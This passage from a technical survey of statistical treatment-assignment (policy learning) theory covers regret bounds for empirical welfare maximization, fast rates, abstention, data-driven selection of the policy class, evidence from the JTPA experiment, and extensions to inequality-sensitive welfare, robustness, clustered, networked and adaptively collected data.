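Localization needs a distance tied to variance. *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) notes that fast rates are hard to obtain from covers that control the largest difference between two functions rather than their root-mean-square difference. In reinforcement learning, where actions also affect later states, Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014), in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, combine localized complexity with a condition on the gap between the values of two actions. They obtain faster rates than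 earlier analyses and allow policy classes that grow with the data.

### Fast rates in a fixed population

*Faster Rates for Policy Learning* (Luedtke and Chambaz, 2017) proves that EWM's regret shrinks faster than 1/√n without a margin condition. The policy class need not contain the first-best policy, and several policies may tie for best. The result requires bounded outcomes, overlap, and nuisance errors that add less than order 1/√n to the welfare estimates. The class must also be Donsker, meaning that √n times the estimation errors of all its policies converges jointly to a Gaussian process. Classes of finite VC dimension meet this condition.

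In the limit, two policies that rarely disagree have almost the same error. EWM's regret tends to zero, so π̂ eventually comes close to an optimal policy, though which one may vary across samples. The difference between the errors of π̂ and that optimal policy therefore shrinks faster than 1/√n, and so does the regret, which it bounds.

This does not contradict the lower bound, because the theorem holds the population fixed while n grows. Suppose the office can only treat everyone or no one, and the course raises or lowers employment by one percentage point from 50%. With 10,000 people, majority rule picks the wrong policy 8% of the time, and with a million it almost never does. But if the effect is only 0.1 points, the rule is again wrong 8% of the time with a million people. For each fixed effect, √n times the regret tends to zero, while the maximum of this product over all effects stays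 near 0.12. Luedtke and Chambaz acknowledge that the constant in their result can be arbitrarily large, and the theorem does not provide a numerical bound for the office's 10,000 people.

They also describe a result for plug-in policies, which treat everyone whose estimated effect τ̂(x) is positive. If no estimate is off by more than e, the policy errs only for people whose true effect is at most e in size. Under the margin condition, these people make up a share of order e^α and each loses at most e, so regret has order e^(1+α). With e of order n^(−1/3) and α = 3, regret falls at the rate n^(−4/3), faster than 1/n. This result requires an unrestricted policy class and an accurate estimate of τ for everyone, which in turn requires assumptions such as smoothness.

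### Letting the policy abstain

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also lets a policy avoid close decisions, by abstaining for some people. The reward for each abstention is the average outcome of choosing between the two treatments by coin flip, plus a bonus b > 0.

Their algorithm splits the sample in half. On the first half it runs EWM and collects all policies whose estimated welfare is close to the maximum. It changes each of these to abstain wherever it disagrees with the EWM policy. On the second half, it picks the changed policy with the highest estimated welfare, bonus included. With known propensities, overlap and finite VC dimension, regret against the best policy that never abstains is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

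(v·ln(n/v) + ln(1/δ)) / (b·η²·n).

The result requires neither a margin condition nor a class that contains the first-best policy. To see where the 1/n comes from, take two policies that disagree about a share P of people. A policy that abstains for exactly those people has welfare

(W(π₁) + W(π₂))/2 + b·P,

because a coin flip averages the two decisions. The error in comparing the policies has order √(v·P/n)/η, apart from logarithms. If P is large, the bonus outweighs the error, and if P is small, the error itself is small. The difference √(v·P/n)/η − b·P never exceeds v/(4b·η²·n).

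The lower bound does not apply because the bonus changes the objective. In the ten-group example, correct decisions gain only γ/2 per person over a coin flip, so abstaining for everyone is better once b exceeds γ/2. Whether the bonus reflects a real gain depends on what happens after an abstention, for example whether a caseworker's decisions are better than coin flips. If a coin flip replaces each abstention and earns no bonus, Sawarni and colleagues still guarantee the usual 1/√n rate, up to a logarithm.

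The fast bound is tighter than the 1/√n bound only in large enough samples. For single cutoffs with b = 0.05 and all unspecified constants set to 1, the fast bound is 0.098 at 10,000 people, compared with 0.070 for the 1/√n bound. At 100,000 people, the fast bound is 0.012 and the 1/√n bound is 0.024.

If the analyst must estimate the propensities, doubly robust scores add a term of order E²/(b·η²), where E bounds the root mean square of the product of the two nuisance errors. The rate remains 1/n if the error in each nuisance function is of order n^(−1/4) in a norm slightly stronger than the root mean square.

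Abstention also yields fast rates for policies that must decide for everyone. If every effect is at least t₀ in absolute value, Sawarni and colleagues run the algorithm with b = t₀/2 and use a third subsample to decide for the people for whom it abstained. A correct decision for such a person gains at least t₀/2 over a coin flip, which makes up for the bonus. The regret bound has order 1/n if any two policies in the class disagree on at most a fixed number of characteristic values. Policies with real-valued cutoffs violate this condition, and their rate depends on how well the analyst can estimate τ.

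The final policy may lie outside the class. In the example with two groups that both benefit, it could treat both groups and achieve higher welfare than any policy in the class. An office legally required to choose from the class cannot use a policy outside it.

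## Choosing the class from data, and how large the bounds are

The bounds so far take the policy class as given, but the office may be free to choose it, for example by deciding how many characteristics a policy can use or how deep a decision tree can be. A small class may contain no good policy, while good policies are harder to find in a large class.

### Estimation error and approximation error

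Let Π₁, Π₂, … be a list of classes, usually ordered from simple to rich, that all lie inside a large class Π. Write π* for the best policy in Π, πₖ for the best policy in Πₖ, and π̂ₖ for the policy that EWM picks from Πₖ. Then

W(π*) − W(π̂ₖ) = [W(π*) − W(πₖ)] + [W(πₖ) − W(π̂ₖ)].

The first bracket is the approximation error, the welfare the office gives up by restricting itself to Πₖ. It shrinks as the class grows. The second is the estimation error, the regret within Πₖ, which typically rises with the size of the class.

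The office can't choose k by comparing the estimates Ŵ(π̂ₖ), because when each class contains the previous one, the largest class always has the highest estimate. Balancing the proven upper bounds would often lead the office to choose too simple a class, because the true estimation errors are probably much smaller than the bounds. With ten variables, counting assignments gave R̂ ≤ 0.086 for trees of depth 2 and R̂ ≤ 0.131 for depth 3. The bounds on the estimation error are twice as large, so the office would use a depth-3 tree only if it raised employment by at least 9 percentage points more than a depth-2 tree.

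### Penalized welfare maximization

Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan instead let the data determine the penalty for each class. Their method, penalized welfare maximization (PWM), runs EWM in every class and picks the k with the highest value of

Ŵ(π̂ₖ) − C(k) − √(k/n).

The penalty C(k) should be about as large as the amount by which Ŵ(π̂ₖ) overstates the true welfare of π̂ₖ. Formally, there must be constants c₀ and c₁ such that for every class, every sample size and every ε > 0

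P(Ŵ(π̂ₖ) − W(π̂ₖ) − C(k) > ε) ≤ c₁·exp(−2c₀nε²).

The penalty may therefore fall short of the overestimate, but rarely by much more than a multiple of 1/√n. Under this condition, the policy π̂ that PWM picks satisfies an oracle inequality at every n:

E[W(π*) − W(π̂)] ≤ min over k of { E[C(k)] + [W(π*) − W(πₖ)] + √(k/n) } + √(ln(e·s)/(2c₀n)),

where s = c₁·Σₖ exp(−2c₀k). Apart from the two terms of order 1/√n, PWM does as well as an analyst who knew in advance which class had the best balance of penalty and approximation error.

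For the proof, let Q be the highest penalized estimate, the one that belongs to π̂. For any k,

W(π*) − W(π̂) = [W(π*) − W(πₖ)] + [W(πₖ) − Q] + [Q − W(π̂)].

The first bracket is the approximation error. In the second, Q is at least the penalized estimate for class k. That estimate is at least Ŵ(πₖ) − C(k) − √(k/n), because π̂ₖ maximizes Ŵ in that class. Since πₖ does not depend on the data, Ŵ(πₖ) has expectation W(πₖ), so the second bracket has expectation at most E[C(k)] + √(k/n).

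The last bracket is positive only if the penalty for the chosen class was too small. Since the choice of class depends on the data, the proof uses a union bound over all classes:

P(Q − W(π̂) > ε) ≤ Σₖ c₁·exp(−2c₀n·(ε + √(k/n))²) ≤ s·exp(−2c₀nε²).

Integrating this probability over ε gives the last term of the inequality. Including √(k/n) keeps s finite when the list of classes is infinite. With a finite list of K classes, the analyst can drop √(k/n) and replace s with c₁·K. It matters little in applications. If welfare is in dollars, √(k/n) for the fifth class is less than 25 cents with only 100 people.

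### Random signs or held-out data

One possible penalty is twice the empirical Rademacher complexity of the class. It meets the tail condition with c₁ = 1 and c₀ = (η/(3M))², by the same bounded-difference argument that justified replacing R with R̂. It uses the whole sample, and the analyst does not need to know the VC dimension of any class.

It takes a long time to compute, because each draw of the signs requires a full run of EWM. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan (2021) report in their *Supplement to "Model Selection for Treatment Choice"* that one optimization over cutoff rules in up to five variables took about an hour and a quarter with 2,000 people. At that speed, a hundred draws for each of six classes would take a month. The penalty can also be too large. For single cutoffs and a course that has no effect, 2R̂ is about twice the average overestimate.

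The holdout penalty needs only one run of EWM per class. The analyst sets aside a fraction ℓ of the sample, runs EWM on the rest, and defines C(k) as the estimated welfare of π̂ₖ on the estimating part minus its estimated welfare on the held-out part. In the PWM objective, the estimate from the estimating part cancels, leaving the held-out welfare of π̂ₖ minus the small term in k. So PWM with this penalty tries each class's policy on new data and keeps the best one. Many analysts would do this without any theory, and Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan regard its formal justification as an important consequence of their results.

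Each π̂ₖ is chosen without the held-out data and is therefore fixed relative to them, so Hoeffding's inequality gives the tail condition with c₀ = ℓ·(η/M)². The held-out estimate is unbiased, so C(k) equals, on average, the amount by which the estimating part overestimates the welfare of π̂ₖ.

Holding out a share ℓ of the data leaves (1 − ℓ)n people for EWM, which multiplies the bound on the estimation error by 1/√(1 − ℓ), but a small ℓ makes the comparison between classes noisy. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan found accurate estimation of the policies much more important than accurate comparison, so they use three quarters of the sample for estimation. For the office, this raises the estimation bound by 15%. With five classes, the last term of the oracle inequality is 0.046 for the holdout and 0.069 for the Rademacher penalty. The holdout's term is smaller whenever ℓ exceeds 1/9, because estimating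 the complexity from the same data multiplies the Rademacher penalty's term by 3. *Data-Driven Policy Learning for Continuous Treatments* (2024) finds that the loss of data to the holdout becomes a prominent drawback only when treatments are continuous.

If the analyst plugs in estimates of unknown propensities, the regret bound gains a term of the same order as the average error in the scores, as it does for EWM.

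### Monotone rules without knowing the right rate

The scholarship rules with a rising grade cutoff illustrate the use of an oracle inequality. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan approximate the cutoff curve by T straight pieces, with T doubling from one class to the next. On each piece, the true curve and its approximation both lie inside a rectangle of width 1/T. The heights of these rectangles add up to at most 1, so their total area is at most 1/T. If the density of the characteristics is at most B, the approximation error is at most B·(M/η)/T.

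These classes have VC dimension at most T + 2. Balancing √(T/n) against 1/T gives T of order n^(1/3) and regret of order n^(−1/3), the rate in the 2018 draft of the article. But every class in the list consists of monotone rules, and with a bounded density the overestimate for all monotone rules together is only of order ln(n)/√n. The average holdout penalty is therefore at most of this order, however large T is. The supplement uses this to improve the rate for PWM to ln(n)/√n. The procedure stayed the same, because PWM balances the actual penalties rather than the analyst's bounds on them.

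EWM over all monotone rules has the same rate, and the supplement proves a lower bound of order 1/√n. Choosing a class therefore cannot improve the rate here by more than a logarithmic factor, so any benefit has to come at ordinary sample sizes.

### A simulation and the JTPA experiment

The supplement tests this in a simulation with five characteristics, each uniform between 0 and 1. Only the first two affect the benefit of treatment, which averages

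50·(2x₂ − (1 − x₁)⁴ − 0.5)

for people with characteristics x. Two others shift the outcome equally with and without treatment, and one is irrelevant. Each person has a 20% chance of treatment, and the outcomes contain uniform noise between −80 and 80. Policies set a cutoff on each characteristic they use, and the classes differ in how many they may use, from none to five. The best such policy uses two and gains 21.3 over treating nobody. Treating everyone gains 15.

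Across 1,000 simulated samples at each sample size, EWM restricted to two characteristics had on average 34% less regret than EWM with all five. PWM, which selects the number from the data, had 19.8% less, more than half of the gain from knowing the right number in advance. In the 2018 draft, a similar simulation with noise only between −20 and 20 gave reductions of 6% and 4%. Restricting the class reduces regret more when the data are noisy, because EWM then has more noise to fit.

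The application uses the National JTPA Study, which randomly assigned applicants' eligibility for job-training services over 18 months. The outcome is total earnings in the 30 months after assignment. A policy determines eligibility from years of education and earnings in the year before assignment. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan require that an eligible applicant would remain eligible with less education or lower earnings, on the grounds that a program open only to better-off applicants may not be politically viable. Their five policy classes range from a straight-line boundary to a separate earnings cutoff at each level of education.

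In the 2018 draft by Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan, PWM selected the second class, a boundary with one kink. After they subtracted the mean from all outcomes, PWM selected the fourth class. Recoding the outcome can therefore change the chosen class as well as the chosen policy.

To compare the methods, the supplement splits the data in half, learns all policies on the first half and estimates their welfare on both halves. The random baseline treats the same share of people as PWM but chooses them at random.

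| Policy | Welfare on the first half | Welfare on the second half (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| EWM, most flexible class | $16,522 | $16,272 ($395) |
| PWM | $16,221 | $16,402 ($384) |
| Random baseline | $15,878 | $16,394 ($265) |

On the first half, EWM's policy appears to beat the random baseline by $644, and PWM's by $343. On the second half, EWM's policy is $122 worse than the baseline and PWM's is $8 better. So nearly all of the apparent benefit of targeting came from fitting noise. PWM does better than EWM by $130, as expected, but the difference could easily be due to chance (one-sided p-value of 0.34). Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan suggest that the monotonicity requirement may prevent useful targeting in these data.

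*Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (2021) avoids choosing a class by using linear programming to optimize over all monotone rules directly. On held-out JTPA data, its rule treats 78% of people and has an estimated gain of $626 per person, compared with $67 for treating everyone. The interval around the $67 runs from −$1,425 to $1,559, so these data provide little evidence about gains of this size.

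### Cross-validation for nonlinear welfare

A single split makes the chosen class depend on which people the analyst held out. In *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare*, Ai, Wu and Zhang (2026) reduce this dependence with cross-validation. They divide the sample into folds, learn a policy from each class on all folds but one, and estimate its welfare on the fold they left out. Each class's score is the average of these estimates over the folds, minus ln(k)/√n. Their welfare criteria need not be averages of individual outcomes and include inequality measures such as the Gini coefficient. They also allow for propensities estimated by machine learning.

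The penalty ln(k)/√n grows much more slowly with k than the √(k/n) in PWM. For the hundredth class, the numerators are 4.6 and 10. The smaller penalty is still large enough for the union bound, because the sum of exp(−c·(ln k)²) over all k is finite for every c > 0. With a finite list of L classes, no penalty is needed, and selecting among them adds a term of order √(ln(L)/n).

After choosing the class, Ai and colleagues keep the policy already learned in it that had the highest welfare on its own held-out fold. They advise against assuming that the oracle inequality still holds if EWM is run again in that class on the full sample. The held-out data were used to evaluate policies learned from part of the sample, and retraining can produce a different and worse policy unless the learning method is stable. Their inequality has the same form as the one for PWM, but it holds only for sufficiently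 large n and its constants are unspecified.

Choosing the policy with the highest held-out welfare estimate brings back a small winner's curse. If the office compares five policies on 2,500 held-out people, the highest estimate can overstate that policy's welfare by up to 0.036 on average. An unbiased estimate requires data not used to make the choice, such as the second half of the JTPA data.

### The published constants

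The theory of class selection avoids numerical bounds on the estimation error, which is an advantage because those bounds can be too large to be useful. The 2018 version of *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* bounds regret by √(V*/n) times the sum of a term for κ(Π), a term for δ and a constant of 435.2. If the course raises the chance of work from 40% to 60% for everyone and the office uses doubly robust scores, then V*, the largest second moment of a difference between two policies' scores, is 1. With 10,000 people, the constant alone contributes 4.35 to the bound, although regret can't exceed 1. Reducing that contribution to 0.1 takes about 19 million people, or 38 million with the constant of about 615 that the proof's steps imply. The theorem also holds only above an unknown sample size, which may be even larger.

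Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound holds at every n, but they leave its universal constant C unspecified. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan trace the constant through the proof and find that C = 36.17 suffices. Expected regret is then at most 36.17·(M/η)·√(v/n), or 0.72 for the office's single cutoffs. This bound is below the maximum possible regret but still almost uninformative.

The bound is even less informative in the supplement's simulation. Outcomes have a range of 360 and the smallest propensity is 0.2, so M/η is 1,800. A class of cutoffs on five characteristics has VC dimension at least 5, so with 2,000 people the bound is at least about 3,300, while the best policy gains only 21.3.

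The table compares these constants with other guarantees for single cutoffs. The last row assumes that the office holds out half of its data.

| Guarantee | What it limits | Bound with 10,000 people | People needed for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 435.2·√(V*/n), V* = 1 | One part of the regret bound | 4.35 | 19 million |
| The same theorem, all terms | Regret, 95% confidence | 5.43 | 30 million |
| 36.17·(M/η)·√(v/n) | Expected regret | 0.72 | 520,000 |
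| Random-walk argument | Expected regret | 0.04 | 1,600 |
| Random walk and bounded differences | Regret, 95% confidence | 0.089 | 7,900 |
| Hoeffding's inequality on held-out data | Error in one policy's estimated welfare, 95% confidence | 0.038 | 1,500 |

Most of the excess in the large bounds comes from proofs that work for every class and every population. A constant this large also makes other terms look small. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan compare 36.17 with the corresponding factor for selecting a class with the Rademacher penalty, 6·√(ln(3.5·M/η)), which is larger only if M/η exceeds 10¹⁵. But for the office, the selection term is 0.167 with the factor as printed and 0.084 with half that factor, which is all the proof needs. Both exceed the 0.04 that the random-walk argument gives for the expected regret within the class of single cutoffs.

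### What held-out data can and cannot replace

A held-out estimate is precise because it concerns a single policy. With 5,000 held-out people, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.038, whether the policy was chosen from two cutoffs or came from a neural network. The normal approximation gives a margin of 0.024 if half of all people find work.

By itself this estimate doesn't bound regret, because it contains no information about how good the best policy in the class is. The estimating half supplies that. Let Ŵ_E and Ŵ_T be the welfare estimates on the estimating half and the held-out half, and let π̂ be the policy that EWM picks on the estimating half. Since Ŵ_E(π*) is at most Ŵ_E(π̂),

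regret ≤ [W(π*) − Ŵ_E(π*)] + [Ŵ_E(π̂) − Ŵ_T(π̂)] + [Ŵ_T(π̂) − W(π̂)].

The middle bracket is the holdout penalty, which the office can compute. The other two brackets each involve a policy that does not depend on the data used to evaluate it, so Hoeffding's argument bounds their sum without a term for the complexity of the class. With halves of 5,000 people, the sum is at most 0.049 with 95% confidence.

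If the course has no effect and half of people find work, the holdout penalty for single cutoffs averages 0.016. The typical regret bound is then 0.065, tighter than the 0.089 in the table even though EWM used only half the data. The argument holds for any class, as long as EWM finds the true maximum. For the memorizing policies the penalty is about 0.6, a correct sign that the office's policy may be far from the best one.

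The uniform bounds are still useful when officials might amend the chosen policy after seeing all the results. They cover every policy in the class at once, so they also hold for the amended policy if it is in the class. A held-out estimate loses its guarantee if officials amend the policy in response to it.

The bounds can also be computed before anyone collects data. Using the random-walk argument, an office planning an experiment to find a single age cutoff can calculate that a sample of about 32,000 people will keep regret below 0.05 with 95% confidence. If it used the bound with the constant of 36.17 instead, it would plan for two million people, and the guarantee would cover only the average regret.

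## Other welfare criteria and dependent data

The bounds so far assume that the welfare estimate is an average over people drawn independently from the population, and that no single term of the average is too large. But an office may care about more than the average outcome, and its data may not come from independent draws. In most such cases, only one step of the proof fails.

### The worst-off fraction

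Fan, Qi and Xu (2026), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, measure a policy by the average outcome of the people who end up worst off. If α is the fraction of the population that counts, this α-expected welfare is

W_α(π) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F_π⁻¹(t) dt,

where F_π⁻¹(t) is the outcome that a share t of people do not exceed if treatments follow π. At α = 1 it is ordinary welfare, and as α tends to zero it approaches the worst outcome anyone has.

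A yes-or-no outcome is too coarse for this criterion, because unless more than 75% of people find work, the worst-off quarter consists entirely of people without work, whatever the policy. So let the outcome be the share of the following year that a person spends in work. Suppose everyone works half the year without the course, while with it three quarters of people work 70% of the year and the rest work 20%. Offering the course to everyone raises the average from 0.5 to 0.575 but lowers the average of the worst-off quarter from 0.5 to 0.2.

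The standard proof fails because the cutoff for the worst-off quarter of outcomes is unknown and depends on both the policy and the population. An estimate that uses the sample cutoff is not an average of independent terms, so it is biased and symmetrization does not apply.

A formula that Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published in 2000 restores an average by adding one auxiliary variable s:

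W_α(π) = max over s of V(π, s), where V(π, s) = s + E[min(Y(π(X)) − s, 0)]/α.

Raising s by a small amount changes V by that amount times 1 − P(Y(π(X)) < s)/α. V therefore rises until a fraction α of people have outcomes below s, and then falls. At the peak, V equals s minus the average shortfall from s among the worst-off fraction α, which is their average outcome. If outcomes lie between 0 and M, so does the best s.

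For any fixed s, V is an ordinary average with an unbiased estimate:

V̂(π, s) = s + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ(π)·min(Yᵢ − s, 0)/α,

where wᵢ(π) is the same inverse-propensity weight as for ordinary welfare. The estimate Ŵ_α(π) is the maximum of V̂(π, s) over s between 0 and M, and the office picks the policy π̂ with the highest Ŵ_α.

The maximum also selects the s that looks best in the sample, so Ŵ_α(π) is too high on average even for a single fixed policy. This bias does not harm the regret bound. Let π* be the best policy under the new criterion, s* its best s in the population, and ŝ the best s for π̂ in the sample. Since V(π̂, ŝ) is at most W_α(π̂), and V̂(π̂, ŝ) is at least V̂(π*, s*),

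W_α(π*) − W_α(π̂) ≤ [V(π*, s*) − V̂(π*, s*)] + [V̂(π̂, ŝ) − V(π̂, ŝ)].

This is the basic inequality with pairs (π, s) in place of policies, so it remains to bound the supremum of V̂ − V over all pairs.

From here the proof runs as before. One person can move V̂ by at most M/(αηn), so McDiarmid's inequality gives a confidence term 1/α times as large. For the worst-off quarter, the office's term rises from 0.0245 to 0.098. Symmetrization bounds the mean of the supremum by 2R_α, where

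R_α = E[ sup (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ wᵢ(π)·min(Yᵢ − s, 0)/α ]

and the supremum runs over both π and s.

To see how much the extra variable enlarges the class, write

min(Yᵢ − s, 0) = −∫₀^s 1{Yᵢ ≤ u} du.

The signed sum becomes an integral over outcome levels u. Replacing the integrand by its positive part and extending the integral to M can only increase it, and it removes s. At each level u, what remains is the ordinary complexity of Π for the outcome 1{Yᵢ ≤ u}, except for the positive part. That adds at most the average positive part of the signed sum for any one policy, which is at most √n/(2η) before dividing by n. Hence

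R_α ≤ (1/α)·[R₁ + M/(2η√n)],

where R₁ is any bound on the ordinary complexity that holds for all outcomes between 0 and M. The extra variable adds the same small amount for every class, and the rate for a class of VC dimension v is (M/(αη))·√(v/n).

For single age cutoffs, the random-walk argument gives R₁ = 0.02, and s adds 0.01, so R_α is at most 0.12 for the worst-off quarter. Regret is at most 2 × 0.12 + 2 × 0.098 ≈ 0.44 with 95% confidence, compared with 0.089 for average welfare. The office would need 24 times as many people, or 240,000, to make the bound as tight as the one for average welfare.

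The factor 1/α is probably larger than necessary when α is small. At the best s, only a fraction α of people have a nonzero shortfall, so the second moment of a term is at most M²/(αη). This suggests an error of order 1/√α, just as using the variance replaced 1/η with 1/√η for ordinary welfare.

Fan and colleagues also cover estimated propensities, using doubly robust scores for min(Y − s, 0). This requires an outcome model that predicts the shortfall accurately for every s. Their regret bound has the same rate and an explicit constant, but it holds only in the limit of large n. If outcomes are uniform between 0 and 1 and the course has no effect, the formula gives about 22 for the office's single cutoffs, although regret cannot exceed 1. Part of the constant does not scale with the unit of measurement, as regret does, so measuring outcomes in ever smaller units makes that part negligible.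 This lowers the figure to 2.7, which is still uninformative.

Burgh and Melo prove a bound that holds for every n and also has a factor 1/α, but for a different version of the criterion. They rank people by the expected outcome given their characteristics, so a group in which half the people work all year and half never work counts as 0.5. They also treat these expected outcomes as known, so the only error comes from sampling the characteristics. Here s enters by subtraction, and the contraction inequality removes the minimum. The extra variable again adds half the range of welfare divided by √n.

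Their two applications show when the choice of welfare criterion changes the policy. In data on 3,010 young American men, the policy may subsidize college for at most half of them. The policy that maximizes the average log wage subsidizes 83% of Black men, while the one that maximizes the average among the worst-off quarter subsidizes nearly all of them. Switching from the first policy to the second lowers the overall average from 6.89 to 6.81 and raises the worst-off quarter's average from 6.28 to 6.45. These estimates rely on whether a man grew up near a college, which only weakly predicts whether he completed college.

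In the JTPA data, by contrast, Burgh and Melo estimate that training benefits only 22% of people. With a budget for half the population and no other restriction on policies, the best policy under every criterion treats only those 22%, because they can gain without anyone else losing. Fan and colleagues restrict JTPA policies to linear eligibility scores, which force trade-offs between people. They find that maximizing the average can leave the worst-off quarter substantially worse off.

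### Inequality and mobility

Some welfare criteria compare people with each other. For example, the standard Gini welfare function, average outcome times one minus the Gini coefficient, equals the expected minimum of two randomly drawn people's outcomes. Terschuur (2025), in *Locally Robust Policy Learning*, estimates such criteria by averaging over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs in the sample. Each person appears in n − 1 pairs, so the terms are dependent and symmetrization cannot flip their signs one at a time. Terschuur instead uses a regrouping that Wassily Hoeffding introduced in 1963, which puts the people in random order and pairs the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. Each order gives n/2 independent pairs, rounded down, and averaging over all orders recovers the average over all pairs. The supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema, so a bound for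 n/2 independent pairs also holds for the full estimate. The policy class hardly grows, because two policies that disagree about a share h of people disagree about at most a share 2h of the pairs. Terschuur obtains the rate √(v/n) in large samples.

For the Gini function there is another route. Fan and colleagues note that it is a weighted average of α-expected welfare over all α:

W_Gini(π) = 2 ∫₀¹ α·W_α(π) dα.

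Integrating the bounds over the levels α gives a finite result, because the weight α cancels the factor 1/α in the error at each level. Burgh and Melo's general theorem for mixtures does not help here, because its bound is proportional to one over the smallest α in the mixture. For single cutoffs, the average overestimate is at most 0.12. This estimate also weights each person once, so one person can change it by at most 4/n. With pairs, the weights multiply and the limit is 8/n.

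Terschuur applies the pairwise method to data on preschool attendance and adult earnings for 2,971 Americans. The rule that most weakens the link between parents' and children's income ranks sends half of the children to preschool. Estimated average earnings under this rule are $35,951, compared with $39,727 under the rule that maximizes average earnings.

### Robustness to a changed population

The people a policy will serve may differ from those in the data. Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, measure a policy by its lowest average outcome over all distributions within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence ρ of the original one. The divergence measures how different two distributions are. At ρ = 0.02, the employment rate under a policy could fall from 60% to about 50%. Duality turns the search over distributions into a search over one number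 λ:

robust welfare = sup over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ·ln E[exp(−Y(π(X))/λ)] − λρ }.

Symmetrization fails because the logarithm of an average is not an average. Taking the supremum over both λ and π leaves an average inside the logarithm, but small values of λ magnify the errors in that average. Blanchet and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that the density of outcomes or, for discrete outcomes, the probability of each possible value is at least some b > 0.

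For continuous outcomes, this helps because robust welfare changes by no more than the largest change in any quantile of the outcome distribution, which is at most 1/b times the largest error in the distribution function. The distribution function at y is the average of 1{Y(π(X)) ≤ y}, so the standard proof can bound its error for all π and y at once. Blanchet and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret of order n^(−1/2), whatever the value of ρ, and a lower bound of the same order. With a yes-or-no outcome, robust welfare rises with the ordinary employment rate, so it ranks policies the same way and the office gains nothing from using it.

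If the distribution of applicants' characteristics x stays the same and only the distribution of outcomes given x can change, the shift may differ at each x. The dual variables are then unknown functions of x. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* estimates them once for each treatment instead of once for each policy, which is enough because a policy assigns one treatment at each x. Robust welfare is again an average of scores, and the added difficulty is in estimating the nuisance functions rather than in bounding the supremum. If the estimated dual functions converge faster than n^(−1/4), regret is of order κ(Π)/√n once n exceeds an unknown threshold.

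### Continuous treatments

Suppose the office can choose any course length between 0 and 1 year. Almost nobody in the data received exactly the length a policy prescribes, so the indicator in the inverse-propensity estimate is almost always zero. *Data-Driven Policy Learning for Continuous Treatments* uses a kernel, which also counts people whose treatment was close to the prescribed one. If lengths were assigned uniformly and the estimate counts everyone within h of the prescribed length, each of them has a weight of 1/(2h). Bounded differences would then give an error of order 1/(h√n). But only a share 2h of people have a nonzero term, so the variance is of order 1/h, and Talagrand's inequality reduces the error to order 1/√(nh). With h = 0.05 and half of all people finding work, the main confidence term falls from 0.122 to 0.053. If the expected outcome has two bounded derivatives in the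 treatment, counting people near the prescribed length adds a bias of order h². The best h is then of order n^(−1/5), and the error shrinks like n^(−2/5), apart from a logarithm, compared with n^(−1/3) under bounded differences.

### Clusters

Treating each household as a single observation, as before, gives the rate √(v/C) for C households of equal size. If clusters differ in size, McDiarmid's inequality gives the same confidence term as a sample of n²/Σⱼmⱼ² independent people, where cluster j has mⱼ people. One workplace with 1,000 connected applicants therefore reduces a sample of 10,000 to the equivalent of about 99, even if everyone else is independent.

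Interference between household members also increases the weights. If a person's outcome can depend in any way on the treatments of everyone in the household, the estimate can use only households where every member's treatment matches the policy. With four members and treatments assigned by fair coin flips, that is one household in 16 on average, so each of these households gets a weight of 16. The office's confidence term is then 0.39 with 2,500 households. Zhang and Imai instead assume that the members' treatments have additive effects on each outcome. The weights then lie between −3 and 5, which halves the term to 0.196.

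### Networks

In a network, a chain of contacts can link everybody, so there may be no independent clusters. Ananth (2026), in *Optimal Treatment Assignment Rules on Networked Populations*, studies a planner who runs an experiment in one connected population, the pilot, and must distribute a limited number of treatments in another, the target. The treatments could be bed nets against malaria, which also protect the neighbors. The analysis replaces independent people with independent inputs, which are each person's own traits and the random factors that decide whether two people are in contact. Restrictions on how far effects spread limit how much a change in one input can alter the welfare contributions. A bound on the average number of contacts is enough, so some people may have very many.

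Ananth also lets a rule choose the whole allocation jointly. Such a rule can give a net to only one of two identical neighbors, whereas a rule applied to each household separately must treat both or neither. This flexibility makes learning harder. There are 15,504 ways to give five nets to 20 households, and about 2 × 10²³ ways to give 25 nets to 100. The regret bound falls with the size of the pilot. It rises with the size of the target, through the Natarajan dimension of the rules and the number of possible combinations of own and neighbors' treatments, so a larger target needs a larger pilot. How much larger is unsettled, because a lower bound matches the dependence on pilot size up to logarithms but not the dependence on target size.

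### Adaptively collected data

An adaptive experiment shifts assignments toward the treatment that has worked better so far. Replacing the first participant can then change every later assignment, so McDiarmid's inequality no longer applies, and symmetrization can no longer swap people between two samples. But given everything that happened earlier, the next person's inverse-propensity term still has mean W(π), because the experimenter knows the current propensity. The deviations from W(π) are therefore martingale differences, and martingale inequalities bound their sum for a single policy. For a whole class of policies, symmetrization works if each person in the imaginary second sample is drawn under the propensities that the actual history produced. Chaining then bounds the resulting martingale with random signs.

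The rate depends on how fast the propensities shrink. If person t receives the less favored treatment with probability of order t^(−a), for some a between 0 and 1, the variance of that person's term grows like t^a and the error of the average is of order n^(−(1−a)/2). With a probability of ½·t^(−1/2), only about 100 of 10,000 people receive that treatment, which limits how precisely any method can evaluate it. Zhan, Ren, Athey and Zhou, in *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data*, give less weight to people with noisier scores. In this example, weights proportional to the propensity reduce the variance by a quarter but don't change the rate. Zhan and co-authors prove upper and lower regret bounds, and their method attains the best possible rate even when propensities tend to zero. Bibaut and co-authors, in *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data*, obtain rate-optimal guarantees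 with a martingale inequality that uses the structure of the weights.

The table lists the rates without constants or the factor M/η.

| Setting | Step that fails | Replacement | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off fraction α | Welfare is not an average | Auxiliary variable s in the supremum | √(v/n)/α |
| Pairwise criteria | Terms share people | n/2 independent pairs | √(v/n) |
| Robust to any shift in the population | Logarithm of an average | Dual variable λ and a density bound | n^(−1/2) |
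| Robust to shifts in outcomes given x | Dual variables depend on x | Estimated dual functions for each treatment | κ(Π)/√n for large n |
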